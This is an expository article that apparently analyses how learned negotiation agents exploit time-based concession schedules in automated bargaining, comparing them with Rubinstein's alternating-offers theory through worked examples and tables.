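# How Learned Negotiation Agents Exploit Predictable Concession Schedules, and What Alternating-Offers Bargaining Theory Predicts

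## Scripted concession and the agents that learn to wait

Automated negotiation is the branch of computer science that builds programs to bargain for people and firms over terms such as the price of a service or a delivery date. Many of these programs concede according to a fixed formula that depends only on time. Others learn to bargain by trial and error, and when they face a program that uses such a formula, they tend to learn that they can get a better deal by waiting.

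In an invented example, a dealer lists a used generator at $1,000 and hands the sale to a program that may go down to $600 and has 20 rounds to close. Its asking price drops by $20 every round, to $980 in round 1, $800 in round 10 and $600 in round 20. The buyer is also a program, and it has bought from this seller thousands of times in simulation. It refuses each price and offers $500 until round 19, when it takes the generator for $620, though its owner would have paid $1,000. The buyer's 18 refusals had no effect on the seller's price, which depended only on the round number.

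### The protocol and its vocabulary

Both programs follow the alternating-offers protocol. One party proposes a deal, and the other either accepts it or makes a counter-offer, which the first party may then accept or counter. Each party has a reservation value, the worst deal it will accept, and ordinarily neither knows the other's. Here the buyer will pay at most $1,000 and the seller will take at least $600. The $400 difference is the surplus they are dividing. At a price of $620, the buyer gets $380 of it and the seller gets $20.

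The deadline, T, is the last round in which a deal is possible, so T = 20 for the generator. If round 20 ends without a deal, the negotiation is at an impasse and neither side gets any of the $400.

Delay can also reduce a deal's value before the deadline. The discount factor, δ, is the fraction of that value that remains after one round of delay. Under the usual scoring, which *Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, 2020) also uses, a deal in round t is worth δ^(t−1) times its face value, and an impasse is worth zero. With δ = 0.99, a buyer's $200 gain from a deal in round 10 is worth about $183.

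A best reply is the strategy that earns the most against a given strategy of the other side. With δ = 0.99, the buyer's best reply to the dealer's program is to hold out until round 20 and pay $600, which is worth about $330 to the buyer after discounting. The buyer in the story stopped one round early and got $317. For a less patient buyer with δ = 0.9, waiting until round 20 is worth only $54, and the best reply is to settle around round 10, at about $800, for a discounted gain of about $77. The same script therefore gets the seller a lower price from the more patient buyer.

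### The Faratin family

The dealer's rule belongs to a family that Faratin, Sierra and Jennings (1998) set out in *Negotiation decision functions for autonomous agents* for programs that buy and sell services. Their test case was British Telecom's process for quoting a customer the cost of a network, in which software agents for sales, design, legal advice and surveying had to agree on prices and completion times. Each agent lacked information about the others' preferences and limits, and in some cases about whether any agreement was possible. An agent can't optimise against unknown preferences, so the designers used rules of thumb instead, the simplest of which depended only on the time left.

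In the notation that Chang uses, a party that follows such a rule demands

u(t) = Pmin + (Pmax − Pmin) × (1 − (t/T)^(1/c))

Here u(t) is the value that the party wants for itself at time t, on a scale from 0 to 1. It falls from Pmax at the start to Pmin at the deadline, and the concession factor, c, determines how it falls in between. The 1998 paper uses β for c and adds a constant that fixes the opening offer, but most later work sets that constant to zero. For the dealer, Pmax = 1 means the whole surplus and a price of $1,000, Pmin = 0 means none of the surplus and a price of $600, and c = 1 produces the even steps of $20.

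The same curve decides what the party accepts. When an offer comes in, the program accepts it if it is at least as good as the demand the program is about to make. In *A Service-Oriented Negotiation Model between Autonomous Agents*, an earlier version of the work, Sierra, Faratin and Jennings point out that an offer that is unacceptable today can become acceptable tomorrow "merely by the fact that time has passed". They meant this as a convenience, but it also means that a buyer can repeat $620 every round and the seller will eventually accept.

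With other values of c the generator goes through very different prices on its way to $600:

| Round (of 20) | c = 0.2 | c = 1 | c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 ($1,000) | 0.75 ($900) | 0.24 ($697) |
| 10 | 0.97 ($988) | 0.50 ($800) | 0.13 ($652) |
| 15 | 0.76 ($905) | 0.25 ($700) | 0.06 ($622) |
| 19 | 0.23 ($690) | 0.05 ($620) | 0.01 ($604) |

A schedule with c below 1 concedes late and is called Boulware, after Lemuel Boulware, a General Electric executive known for opening labour talks with what amounted to a final offer. A schedule with c above 1 concedes early and is called Conceder. The first demand of the Conceder in the table is about $780, which already gives away more than half of the surplus, so even a buyer who settles quickly does well against it. The Boulware seller concedes almost nothing for ten rounds and then drops its demand by $305 in the last five, so nearly all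 of its concessions go to a buyer who stays until the end.

That late collapse doesn't fit the name "Boulware", which originally meant holding to the opening offer. Sierra and colleagues were aware of this and noted that their Boulware tactics assume a very narrow range between the opening and reservation values, so that the last offer hardly differs from the first. With a range of $400, the same formula produces a seller who appears firm for fifteen rounds and then concedes sharply.

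### Why designers use a clock

Nguyen, Wang and Bras (2026), in *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation*, still build on the 1998 rule in a system for freight brokerages, which settle thousands of rates with trucking carriers every day. A language model may word the messages, but the formula sets every price. The formula's most obvious attraction is that it costs next to nothing to run. It also gives the same price for the same inputs, so an auditor can trace any rate back to them.

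Another attraction of clock-driven rules is that they reliably end in a deal. Sierra and colleagues proved that two parties who both follow time-dependent rules on a single issue always agree if their acceptable ranges overlap and their deadlines coincide. This is because, by the deadline, each has conceded as far as its reservation value. If the seller will then accept $600 and the buyer will pay $1,000, one of them must have an offer it can accept.

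Faratin and colleagues ran nine groups of tactics against one another in bargaining over price alone. They drew the two sides' deadlines separately and included tactics that ignored the clock. Boulware players got good prices when they reached a deal, but they closed far fewer deals than the rest. Near-linear tactics did best overall, whether deadlines were long or short. This result is useful for choosing a scripted tactic to use against other scripted tactics. However, no player learned anything from one negotiation to the next, so the ranking doesn't show how a linear seller would fare against a buyer who has worked out that it is linear.

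Legible rules have the same weakness, because an opponent can infer a rule that an auditor can read. Chang's survey of earlier work includes neural networks that predict an opponent's concession factor from its offers, once it is known that the opponent's concessions depend on time.

The 1998 paper did not say what c should be. As Nguyen and colleagues describe it, the paper left the system builder to choose the constant and named the choice as an open problem. Fifteen years of competition did not settle it either. *Optimal Non-adaptive Concession Strategies with Incomplete Information*, by Baarslag, Hadfi and colleagues, examined the standard tactics and two winners of the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, a tournament for bargaining programs. It judged that their designers had "selected rather arbitrarily" how the curves should fall. The existing advice conflicts, since Sierra and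 colleagues had a narrow range in mind for Boulware, while Nguyen and colleagues use it for wide ones. Nguyen and colleagues divide 3 by the percentage spread between the broker's floor and its target rate, so a 1% spread gives c = 3 and a 15% spread gives c = 0.2. They reason that the broker may as well close quickly when little margin is at stake, but should hold firm when a lot is.

Baarslag and colleagues tried to derive the curve instead. Their example is a house seller with an opening price of $300,000 and a reservation price of $250,000, who thinks the buyer's limit is equally likely to lie anywhere between the two. With a single offer to make, the seller should ask $275,000. With two, it should ask $281,250 first and then $275,000, and with ten it should start at $293,055. Each price balances the chance that the buyer accepts now against the value of the remaining offers. The resulting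 schedule never falls below $275,000, unlike a formula that ends at the reservation price by construction.

But the derivation assumes that the buyer takes the first offer within its limit instead of waiting for a better one. A buyer that can wait and knows a $275,000 offer is coming has reason to refuse the first nine offers.

### Rules that watch the other side

From here on, a concession schedule means a rule that fixes in advance, as a function of time alone, what a party demands and accepts. Every rule discussed so far fits this definition. Faratin and colleagues also described rules that depend on other scarce resources, such as the number of rival parties at the table, and work in much the same way. The rules in their remaining family differ fundamentally because they respond to what the other side does.

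The best known imitative tactic is tit for tat. A seller using the absolute version answers a $20 rise in the buyer's offer with a $20 cut in its own price. The relative version matches the concession in percentage terms, and a third version averages over several past rounds. Against the buyer who repeated $500 for 18 rounds, such a seller has no concession to match, so it holds its price and the buyer gains nothing by waiting. Sierra and colleagues recommended imitative tactics for an agent because they can "protect it from being exploited by other agents".

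The drawback of this protection is that two tit-for-tat players can wait for each other forever if they have no deadline, and the proof of agreement no longer applies. In the 1998 tournament, the imitators performed steadily but at most equalled the best of the other tactics. Designers can also combine the clock with imitation. Suppose the dealer's program would take $20 off if it followed the clock alone, and the buyer has not moved. If the program gives the clock three times the weight of imitation, it takes off $15, so a stubborn buyer still gets the concession, but more slowly.

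More recent programs respond to an estimate of the opponent's whole strategy. The tournament agent in *ChargingBoul* (2025) classifies its opponents as Boulware, Conceder or hardliner (a program that barely concedes). Against a Boulware opponent, it holds back its own large concessions until it estimates that the opponent is within about 15% of its minimum. It makes no such late concession to a Conceder, which should agree anyway, or to a hardliner, on the reasoning that an impasse hurts the hardliner more over a whole tournament. A program can therefore wait for an opponent's late concessions without having learned to, because its designers worked out the strategy and coded it in.

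A strategy that concedes on a fixed schedule is easy to confuse with one that responds to its opponent, because names tend to describe how a strategy feels to the person facing it. One simulated carrier in the freight experiments is called "Deadline Exploiter", but its concessions depend only on time, not on anything the broker does. It concedes almost nothing early on and then concedes rapidly after round 7, following the curve t^5 (the c = 0.2 column of the table). A broker who could wait would find that it concedes as readily as the dealer's program.

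### Negotiators that learn

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which actions that led to higher reward become more likely. To train a buyer this way, a developer has it negotiate many times, usually in simulation, and scores each negotiation by the discounted surplus the buyer obtained, with zero for an impasse. At first the buyer accepts and refuses roughly at random. Occasionally it refuses for a long time and gets a better price, and training then makes long refusals slightly more common. The buyer can learn to wait without being shown the seller's formula or told that one exists.

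A learned negotiator is an agent whose offers and acceptances come from training, on rewards or on data, rather than from a hand-written rule. Chang trained one neural network to make offers and another to decide when to accept, against clock-driven opponents, tit for tat and copies of themselves. Chang reports that the networks learned to exploit the clock-driven opponents. Chang also compares a deadline to the cliff edge in a standard reinforcement learning problem, where the reward keeps improving as the learner approaches the edge, but one step too far loses all of it. A learner that has missed the deadline a few times may well settle for $620 in round 19.

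In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein analyzed the same protocol and showed how two rational, impatient parties who alternate offers will divide a surplus. Unlike the players in Rubinstein's model, the dealer's program does not account for the cost of delay or the buyer's next move. The model and the scripts are still described in the same terms, discount factors and best replies, but a designer who must choose c before any learner arrives would also like to know whether bargaining theory can predict which schedules will be exploited.

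## What Rubinstein's model predicts, and why nobody in it concedes

Economists long thought that no theory could predict how two bargainers would split a surplus. According to *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989), most attributed the split to "bargaining ability", and even the founders of game theory, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, left it to the players' psychology. John Nash broke with this view in 1950. Rubinstein's 1982 model went further by describing the bargaining itself, offer by offer. In that model, the split depends only on how patient each party is.

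The generator sale fits the model once both parties know each other's limits, $1,000 and $600, and the deadline is removed. The seller makes the first offer. Each round allows one proposal, so a refusal delays any agreement by a round. Earlier offers are not binding, and if the two never agree, both get nothing. The seller's discount factor is δ1 and the buyer's is δ2.

### Threats that nobody would carry out

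A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which each is a best reply to the other. This requirement does not determine the price of the generator, because every possible split of the $400 can be the outcome of a Nash equilibrium. *Binding Agreements I* (Ray, 2006) shows how to construct an equilibrium for any split. Each party always proposes that split, say $300 for the buyer and $100 for the seller, and always refuses anything worse for itself. Neither can gain by changing its strategy alone, because the other would keep refusing.

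But the refusals are not believable. Suppose the seller offers the buyer a gain of $295 instead of $300. The buyer's strategy is to refuse and collect $300 in the next round. With δ2 = 0.95, that $300 is worth only $285 now, so the buyer would do better to accept the $295.

Rubinstein therefore used a stricter requirement, the economist Reinhard Selten's subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each strategy is the best reply to the other at every point of the game, including points the players never reach. A threat to hold out counts only if the party making it would still want to carry it out when the time came. Otherwise, as Binmore and colleagues put it, the opponent can dismiss it as "mere bombast".

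### Two indifference conditions

Osborne (2018), in the microeconomics lectures *ECO2030*, finds the equilibrium by starting from a guess. After any two refusals, the same party is about to propose, with the same surplus to divide and unlimited time ahead, so the game looks just as it did before. It is therefore natural to look for an equilibrium in which each party always makes the same proposal and holds the other's proposals to the same minimum.

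Let x be the share of the surplus that the seller keeps whenever it proposes, and y the share that the buyer keeps whenever it proposes. When the seller proposes, the buyer can refuse and get y one round later, which is worth δ2 × y now. The buyer would turn down anything less, and the seller has no reason to give anything more, so the seller offers exactly that amount:

1 − x = δ2 × y

When the buyer proposes, the same reasoning applies to the seller:

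1 − y = δ1 × x

Each equation leaves the responding party indifferent between accepting and refusing. Replacing y in the upper equation with 1 − δ1x, its value from the lower one, gives 1 − x = δ2(1 − δ1x), and therefore

x = (1 − δ2) / (1 − δ1δ2)

With δ = 0.95 on both sides, x is 0.05/0.0975, or 0.513. The seller asks for about $805 in round 1 and the buyer accepts at once, keeping 0.487 of the surplus, or $195. The fractions 0.513 and 0.487 are the seller's and buyer's Rubinstein shares.

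The buyer accepts even though refusing would be worth exactly as much. If the buyer refused when indifferent, the seller would have to add something to the offer, and however little the seller added, half as much would also have worked. The seller would then have no best offer, so there would be no equilibrium.

Battigalli (2023), in *Bargaining with Alternating Offers*, checks the guess with the one-deviation principle, under which it is enough to show that no party can gain by changing a single decision and then returning to its plan. If the seller asks for $850 instead of $805, the buyer refuses and offers $795 in the next round, which the seller accepts. The seller's gain of $195 comes a round late and is worth $185, less than the $205 it would have gained by asking for $805. If the buyer instead refuses the $805, its gain of $205 comes a round later and is worth $195, the same as it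 would have gained by accepting.

### Why no other split survives

Avner Shaked and John Sutton found a short proof that no other equilibrium leads to a different split, even if the parties use more complicated strategies. The proof shows that the most and the least a proposer could get in equilibrium are the same.

Suppose again that both discount factors are 0.95. In any equilibrium, a proposer gets at most the whole surplus, 1. A responder who refuses becomes the proposer one round later, so refusing is worth at most 0.95 now, and the responder will accept any offer above that. A proposer can therefore always secure 0.05. A responder can then get at least 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 by refusing, so no proposer can get more than 0.9525. Refusing is then worth at most 0.905, which raises the proposer's minimum to 0.095. Repeating these steps keeps narrowing the range, and both limits on the proposer's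 share converge to 0.513.

Ray gives the argument in symbols. If m is the least and M the most that a proposer gets in any equilibrium, then with equal discount factors m ≥ 1 − δM and M ≤ 1 − δm. Together, these inequalities imply that m ≥ 1/(1 + δ) and M ≤ 1/(1 + δ), so both must equal 1/(1 + δ). A proposer can't exceed the upper limit by deliberately making an offer that will be rejected and waiting, because the most it could get that way is δM, which is less than M. Immediate agreement follows from the same reasoning, since a proposer always does better with an offer that the other side accepts now.

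Binmore and colleagues point out that the equilibrium may not be unique if the parties can divide the surplus only in coarse steps. Suppose they must split a dollar in whole cents, and the discount factor δ is above 0.99. A party that expects 50 cents next round loses less than half a cent by waiting, so it would reject 49 cents now. Threats to hold out are then believable again, and any division of the dollar can be an equilibrium. This matters for software because many automated negotiations are limited to a fixed list of possible deals. Uniqueness also fails with three parties, where any split can be an equilibrium once δ is at least 0.5.

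### What patience is worth

Equal discount factors give nearly equal shares. Small differences in patience change the price of the generator a good deal:

| Seller's δ | Buyer's δ | Seller's share | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.513 | $805 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.503 | $801 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.690 | $876 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.345 | $738 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.840 | $936 |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.168 | $667 |

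A buyer who loses 1% a round instead of 5% pays the same seller $138 less, because the ratio of the two discount rates determines the split. Each side's rate is r = −ln δ, with r1 for the seller and r2 for the buyer. The seller's share approaches r2/(r1 + r2) as the time between offers approaches zero. A seller with δ = 0.95 has a rate of 0.051 and a buyer with δ = 0.99 has a rate of 0.010, so the buyer is about five times as patient and gets about five times as much of the surplus.

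The advantage of proposing first disappears in the same limit. It is already small in the table, worth about $10 to the seller when both sides have δ = 0.95. *Information Bargaining* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the model that picks the first proposer at random, so neither side has the advantage on average.

All of this assumes that delay takes a percentage off the deal. If each party instead loses a fixed sum per round, the outcome is far more lopsided. Suppose waiting costs the seller $2 a round and the buyer $3. The seller, who proposes first, gets the entire $400. If waiting instead costs the seller $3 and the buyer $2, the seller gets $2. With small and equal costs there are many equilibria, and in some of them the parties reject offers before they settle. Predicting a real negotiation therefore requires knowing the form of the delay cost as well as its size.

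A buyer may also be able to go elsewhere. In the usual version of the model, a party can leave only after refusing an offer, and its alternative affects the price only if that alternative is worth more than what the party would get by bargaining. With δ = 0.95 on both sides, a buyer who could gain $150 from another dealer still pays $805, because the seller knows the buyer would do worse by leaving. If the other dealer's deal is worth $250, the seller has to match it and the price falls to $750.

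Rubinstein's model also gave economists a new reason to use Nash's 1950 solution, in which rational parties choose the deal that maximizes the product of their gains over no deal. For the generator, that means $200 each. Nash derived this from general principles, without describing any offers. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) showed that alternating offers approach the same split as the pressure to settle becomes very small, provided that the utilities and the disagreement point reflect whether that pressure comes from impatience or from the risk that talks break down. If each refusal carries a 5% chance of ending the negotiation permanently and leaving both sides with nothing, two risk-neutral parties who don't mind waiting split the surplus just as they would with δ = 0.95. The discount factor can therefore make sense even for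 a program that has no preference for an early deal, if its counterpart might leave.

### Demands that never fall

With δ = 0.95 for both sides, the seller's complete strategy is to ask for $805 and accept any offer of at least $795. The buyer's strategy is to offer $795 and accept any price up to $805. Neither strategy depends on the round number. After 18 refusals, the dealer's program from the previous section has come down from $980 to $620, but a seller in Rubinstein's model is still asking for $805. A buyer who refuses that price in round 1 and accepts it in round 3 gets the same $195 surplus, worth $176 after the delay.

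Nobody concedes in Rubinstein's 1982 model, because a refusal leaves the remaining game unchanged and the seller learns nothing from it, already knowing the buyer's limit and discount factor. Gradual concession can be rational when limits are private or when a party might be stubborn, but the model includes neither condition.

Oddly, players using constant strategies don't learn from each other's past offers. In their 1989 survey, Binmore and colleagues imagine a player who is supposed to offer an even split but has demanded 60:40 every time so far. The other player must still believe that the next offer will be 50:50. Binmore and colleagues thought this too strong to assume from the start. Rubinstein didn't have to assume it, because his proof allows for every possible strategy and shows that only constant ones can form an equilibrium. But an equilibrium buyer that had watched the price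 fall by $20 a round for nine rounds would still expect the seller to ask for $805 next.

### What a deadline changes

Most automated negotiations have a last round. Ingolf Ståhl analyzed alternating offers with a last round a decade before Rubinstein's paper. He used backward induction, solving the final round first and then working back to the start.

If only one round remains, the party that proposes takes everything, because the alternative for the other side is nothing. This is the ultimatum game. With two rounds left, the responder knows that it will take everything in the next round, which is worth δ now, so the proposer must offer δ and keeps 1 − δ. With three rounds left, the responder would keep 1 − δ after refusing, so the proposer offers δ(1 − δ) and keeps 1 − δ + δ². Every extra round adds another term with the opposite sign. For N rounds and equal discount factors, the first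 proposer's share comes to

(1 − (−δ)^N) / (1 + δ)

MobLab's *Bargaining*, a guide to running the game in classrooms, gives the same result as two formulas, one for an odd number of rounds and one for an even number. The distinction matters because the seller proposes in every odd-numbered round, so an odd total gives the seller the last proposal and an even total gives it to the buyer. With δ = 0.95:

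| Number of rounds | Seller's share | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | $1,000 |
| 2 | 0.050 | $620 |
| 3 | 0.953 | $981 |
| 10 | 0.206 | $682 |
| 11 | 0.805 | $922 |
| 20 | 0.329 | $732 |
| 21 | 0.687 | $875 |
| 100 | 0.510 | $804 |
| 101 | 0.516 | $806 |

The shares for one, two and three rounds are the same as the bounds in the uniqueness proof. Each pass of that proof in effect adds a round to a game with a deadline, and as the deadline moves later, the outcome converges to the Rubinstein share.

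With 20 rounds, the price is still far from the one Rubinstein's model predicts. Adding one round raises the price by $143, only because the seller then makes the last proposal instead of the buyer. The increase is larger when both sides are more patient. With δ = 0.99 for both, the price is $637 with 20 rounds and $964 with 21, because a party that loses little by waiting can gain more from making the last proposal. Whoever sets the number of rounds therefore largely sets the price, at least when the players can reason back from the last round to the first.

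A deadline also makes the parties' planned demands change over time. In the 20-round game, the seller asks for $732 in round 1, would ask for $724 in round 3, and would be down to $620 in round 19, when the buyer is about to make the final proposal. This resembles a concession schedule, but the price falls too slowly to reward waiting. The buyer gains $268 by accepting $732 in round 1. Waiting for $724 is worth $249 after discounting, and waiting for $620 is worth $151. The buyer therefore accepts in round 1, and the later demands are never made. The dealer's program also asks for $620 in round 19. It differs from the rational seller mainly at the start, where it asks for $980 and the buyer does better by refusing.

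### What a scripted opponent breaks

Binmore and colleagues adopted Nash's description of the bargainers as "highly rational" and "equal in bargaining skill". They also warned that their theory would be of little more than background interest to people who write manuals on bargaining technique. A designer choosing a concession factor is doing much the same work as those writers, so it matters where the dealer's program departs from the model.

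The program isn't rational in the model's sense. It refuses $795 in round 2 because its formula calls for $960 at that point, and it later accepts $620. A seller who looked ahead would not do this at any discount factor. The program has no discount factor, since nothing in its formula measures what delay costs its owner.

Rationality must also be common knowledge, meaning that each party is rational, knows that the other is, knows that the other knows it, and so on. The squeezing argument depends on this because each pass relies on one more step of reasoning about the other side's reasoning. A buyer that knows it faces a script can't take even the early steps, and the script holds no beliefs about the buyer.

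Rubinstein's model also assumes that each party knows the other's reservation value and discount factor. Faratin and colleagues designed their rules for agents that lacked this information. A learned buyer may never acquire it either. After thousands of simulated sales, it can predict the price in round 19 without any estimate of what the generator is worth to the seller.

The model also excludes binding commitments. If the seller could bind itself to hold out for a given share, the buyer could do no better than accept the rest, and the split would again be indeterminate. Binmore and colleagues set this possibility aside because Thomas Schelling had argued convincingly that people find it very hard to bind themselves. Software can do this easily, since a program does what its code specifies until someone changes it. The dealer has therefore made the kind of commitment that the theory leaves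 out, but it has committed to conceding rather than to holding out.

The equilibrium strategy therefore does poorly against the dealer's program. Suppose both sides have δ = 0.99. A buyer who follows Rubinstein's rule refuses anything much above $800, settles about halfway through the schedule, and gets a discounted gain of less than $200. The best reply is to wait until round 20, which yields a discounted gain of about $330.

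The equilibrium does supply a benchmark. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) bases its efficiency standard for language-model agents on it. By the same benchmark, a script's concession schedule is exploitable if the best reply to it earns more than the Rubinstein share, which is the amount the same party would get from a rational opponent. At δ = 0.99 that share is worth $199 to the buyer of the generator, so the dealer's program is exploitable by a wide margin.

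The reasoning behind the equilibrium also applies against a scripted seller, though it gives a different answer. The buyer still compares the current offer with the discounted value of refusing it. With a rational seller, that value depends on the seller's calculations, which depend in turn on the buyer's. The buyer can calculate a scripted seller's future offers from the formula, so it only has to choose the best round in which to stop.

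## Which schedules reward waiting

A buyer who knows the script should accept the offer with the highest discounted value. The buyer's offered share of the $400 surplus grows each round, but each round of delay makes any given share worth less.

### The best moment to stop

Take the simplest members of the Faratin family, in which the seller opens by demanding everything (Pmax = 1) and has given everything away by the deadline (Pmin = 0). At time t the seller demands 1 − (t/T)^(1/c), which leaves (t/T)^(1/c) for the buyer. A buyer who accepts at that moment earns

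V(t) = δ^t × (t/T)^(1/c)

Chang finds the maximum by setting the derivative of this expression to zero. Taking logarithms first makes the algebra shorter and doesn't change the answer, because ln V rises and falls with V. With r = −ln δ,

ln V(t) = −rt + (1/c) ln t − (1/c) ln T

The slope of this curve is 1/(ct) − r. It starts out positive, shrinks as t grows, and reaches zero exactly once, at

t* = 1/(cr)

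V therefore rises until t* and falls afterwards. If t* is later than the deadline T, V is still rising then, so the buyer should wait until T and take the whole surplus.

The deadline appears only in the last term of ln V, which is a constant. Chang notes that the stopping time depends only on the concession factor and the discount rate, unless the deadline comes first. A longer deadline reduces the buyer's gain from every offer by the same proportion, so the buyer stops at the same time but gets less. With δ = 0.95, a buyer facing the linear seller stops after 19.5 rounds and pays $610 if the deadline is 20 rounds, or $922 if it is 100. The timing also stays the same if the seller keeps some of the surplus at the deadline, because this too reduces the buyer's gain from every offer equally.

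Two simplifications in the formula don't meaningfully change when the buyer should stop. The formula lets the buyer stop between rounds, and it discounts by δ^t where Chang's scoring rule uses δ^(t−1). The extra factor of δ lowers every value by the same 5% when δ = 0.95. If the buyer can stop only at whole rounds, a buyer with δ = 0.95 is indifferent between rounds 19 and 20 of the linear schedule, because 95% of the surplus in round 19 is worth the same as all of it in round 20.

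### Growth against the discount rate

The two terms in the slope are both rates. The buyer's offer grows at the proportional rate 1/(ct), and delay erodes it at the rate r. The same comparison works for schedules outside the Faratin family. If g(t) is the share that a script offers at time t, and g′(t) is the speed at which that share is rising, waiting a moment longer pays as long as

g′(t)/g(t) > r

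When time is counted in whole rounds, waiting one round is better only if the next offer is more than 1/δ times the current one. The offer must rise by more than 5.3% when δ = 0.95 and by more than 1.0% when δ = 0.99.

Waiting is worthwhile only if the next price cut is large relative to the gain the buyer could already have. The dealer's linear program takes $20 off the price every round, so the buyer's gain grows by a smaller percentage each time. The cut after round 1 doubles the gain from $20 to $40, the cut after round 10 adds 10%, and the cut after round 19 adds 5.3%, which is just enough to make up for the delay.

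A buyer has no reason to wait if the gain on offer never grows faster than r. Suppose the dealer's program still comes down to $600 in 20 even steps, but opens at $802 instead of $1,000. The buyer can gain $198 immediately, and each step adds only about $10, which is 5.1% at first and less later on. A buyer with δ = 0.95 accepts the opening price, gaining $3 more than the $195 it would get from a rational seller in Rubinstein's model. A buyer with δ = 0.99 would refuse, because even the last step adds 2.6%. The seller therefore has to guess how patient the buyer is to tell whether its schedule rewards waiting.

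Waiting can be worthwhile even when the buyer's gain will grow little in the next round, because it may grow faster later. Suppose a Boulware seller with c = 0.2 opens at $960 and ends at $600. The buyer's gain grows by less than 1% a round for the first five rounds, so a buyer who looked only one round ahead would accept a gain of $40. By waiting until round 20, the same buyer would gain $400, worth $143 after discounting at δ = 0.95. In general, waiting from time s to time t is worthwhile if the gain's average growth rate over that period, ln(g(t)/g(s))/(t − s), is greater than the discount rate r. In this example it is 11.5%, more than twice the discount rate. If the seller's opening offer leaves the buyer no gain, the growth rate is 1/(ct), which only falls over time, so looking one round ahead is enough.

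### What the best reply earns

Waiting can be the buyer's best reply to a script and still leave it with less than it would get from a rational seller. Suppose T = 20 and both sides have δ = 0.95, so r = 0.0513. A rational seller would give the buyer its Rubinstein share of 0.487 in the first round. Against the linear script, the buyer does best by waiting 19.5 rounds for 97% of the surplus, which is worth only 0.359 after discounting. Because this is less than 0.487, the linear schedule is not exploitable at this discount factor.

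A Conceder with c = 5 is exploitable. The buyer waits just 3.9 rounds, until the offer reaches 72% of the surplus, and earns 0.590. Substituting t* into V gives the value of the best reply for any c whose best moment falls before the deadline:

V* = (1/(e × c × r × T))^(1/c)

Here e is the base of natural logarithms. V* rises with c and passes 0.487 at about c = 2.9, so only schedules that concede faster than that are exploitable. For any c below 1/(rT), which is 0.975 here, the buyer waits until the deadline and earns δ^T, or 0.358.

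A buyer who waits for the Boulware seller to concede late gets the whole surplus, but only after 20 rounds of delay. At δ = 0.95, that delay reduces the value of the surplus by 64%, so waiting yields less than a quick deal with a rational seller would.

All the schedules in this family are exploitable if the buyer is patient enough. A buyer who waits until the deadline gets at least δ^T under any of them, so they are all exploitable when δ^T is greater than the buyer's Rubinstein share, δ/(1 + δ). This happens when δ is above about 0.965 with 20 rounds, or above about 0.993 with 100 rounds. Because the Rubinstein share of two equally patient parties is close to a half, the condition is roughly that waiting for the deadline would lose less than half of the surplus.

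These thresholds depend a little on when discounting starts. If a deal in round 1 keeps its full value, as it does in Chang's scoring rule, the critical concession factor at δ = 0.95 falls from 2.9 to 2.5, and the critical discount factor falls from 0.965 to 0.963.

### Who pays for the waiting

"Exploitable" describes only what the buyer earns, so the table lists the buyer's gain, the seller's loss, and the surplus both sides lose to delay separately. All three are fractions of the surplus, for T = 20 and δ = 0.95. The buyer's gain is measured from its Rubinstein share of 0.487, and the seller's loss from its share of 0.513.

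| c | Buyer stops at | Buyer earns | Seller earns | Destroyed by delay | Buyer's gain | Seller's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20.0 | 0.358 | 0.000 | 0.642 | −0.129 | 0.513 |
| 1 | 19.5 | 0.359 | 0.009 | 0.632 | −0.129 | 0.504 |
| 2 | 9.7 | 0.423 | 0.183 | 0.393 | −0.064 | 0.330 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 0.493 | 0.224 | 0.283 | 0.005 | 0.289 |
| 4 | 4.9 | 0.547 | 0.232 | 0.221 | 0.060 | 0.281 |
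| 5 | 3.9 | 0.590 | 0.228 | 0.181 | 0.103 | 0.284 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 0.717 | 0.188 | 0.095 | 0.230 | 0.325 |

Rational players would agree at once and share the full surplus. Compared with that outcome, the seller's loss always equals the buyer's gain plus the surplus destroyed, apart from rounding.

For c = 1, nearly all of it has disappeared. The linear seller earns 0.009, or about $4 of the $400. The buyer is also worse off than it would be against a rational seller, so a designer who checked only whether the schedule was exploitable would approve it.

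The seller earns the most at about c = 4, where it gets 0.232, or $93. The buyer can still exploit that schedule, but the seller does much better than with the linear one because the buyer settles after five rounds instead of twenty, which leaves more to share. Faratin and colleagues found that near-linear tactics did best in their tournament, where no agent learned to wait. Against a buyer who plays the best reply at this discount factor, the seller should concede much earlier, though not as early as at c = 10, where it gives up more in price than it gains by settling sooner.

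The exact round in which the buyer stops also affects the seller's payoff far more than the buyer's. Against the linear script, V is nearly flat around its peak. A buyer who stops in round 15 earns 0.347 instead of 0.359, or 3% less, but the seller then gets 0.116 instead of 0.009. Researchers who record only the learner's score could therefore miss most of the damage to the other side, or wrongly conclude that a learner with a mediocre score is harmless.

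### A benchmark with a deadline

The Rubinstein share comes from a game that can go on forever, but the script has a last round. Backward induction gives a different benchmark, which is the share the buyer would get from a rational seller in a game of exactly 20 rounds. That share depends on who proposes last, so the table gives both cases.

| Benchmark | Buyer's share, δ = 0.95 | Exploitable schedules | Buyer's share, δ = 0.99 | Exploitable schedules |
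|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deadline, seller proposes first | 0.487 | c above 2.9 | 0.497 | all |
| 20 rounds, buyer proposes last | 0.671 | c above 7.7 | 0.908 | c above 29 |
| 20 rounds, seller proposes last | 0.329 | all | 0.092 | all |

If the buyer proposes last, even the c = 5 script makes the buyer wait for 0.590, whereas a rational seller would concede 0.671 immediately. At δ = 0.99, the dealer's linear program is worth 0.818 to a buyer who waits until the end. That is far more than the Rubinstein share of 0.497 but less than the 0.908 that a rational seller facing this deadline would concede.

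If the seller proposes last, the comparison reverses. A rational seller would keep everything in the final round, but the script makes its most generous offer then, so it gives up a strong bargaining position whatever the value of c.

Adding a single round can thus reverse a schedule's label, although the script and the best reply to it hardly change. This is a reason to report what each side earns alongside any label. At δ = 0.95, for example, the linear seller collects $4 under all three benchmarks.

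### Reading the schedule from its offers

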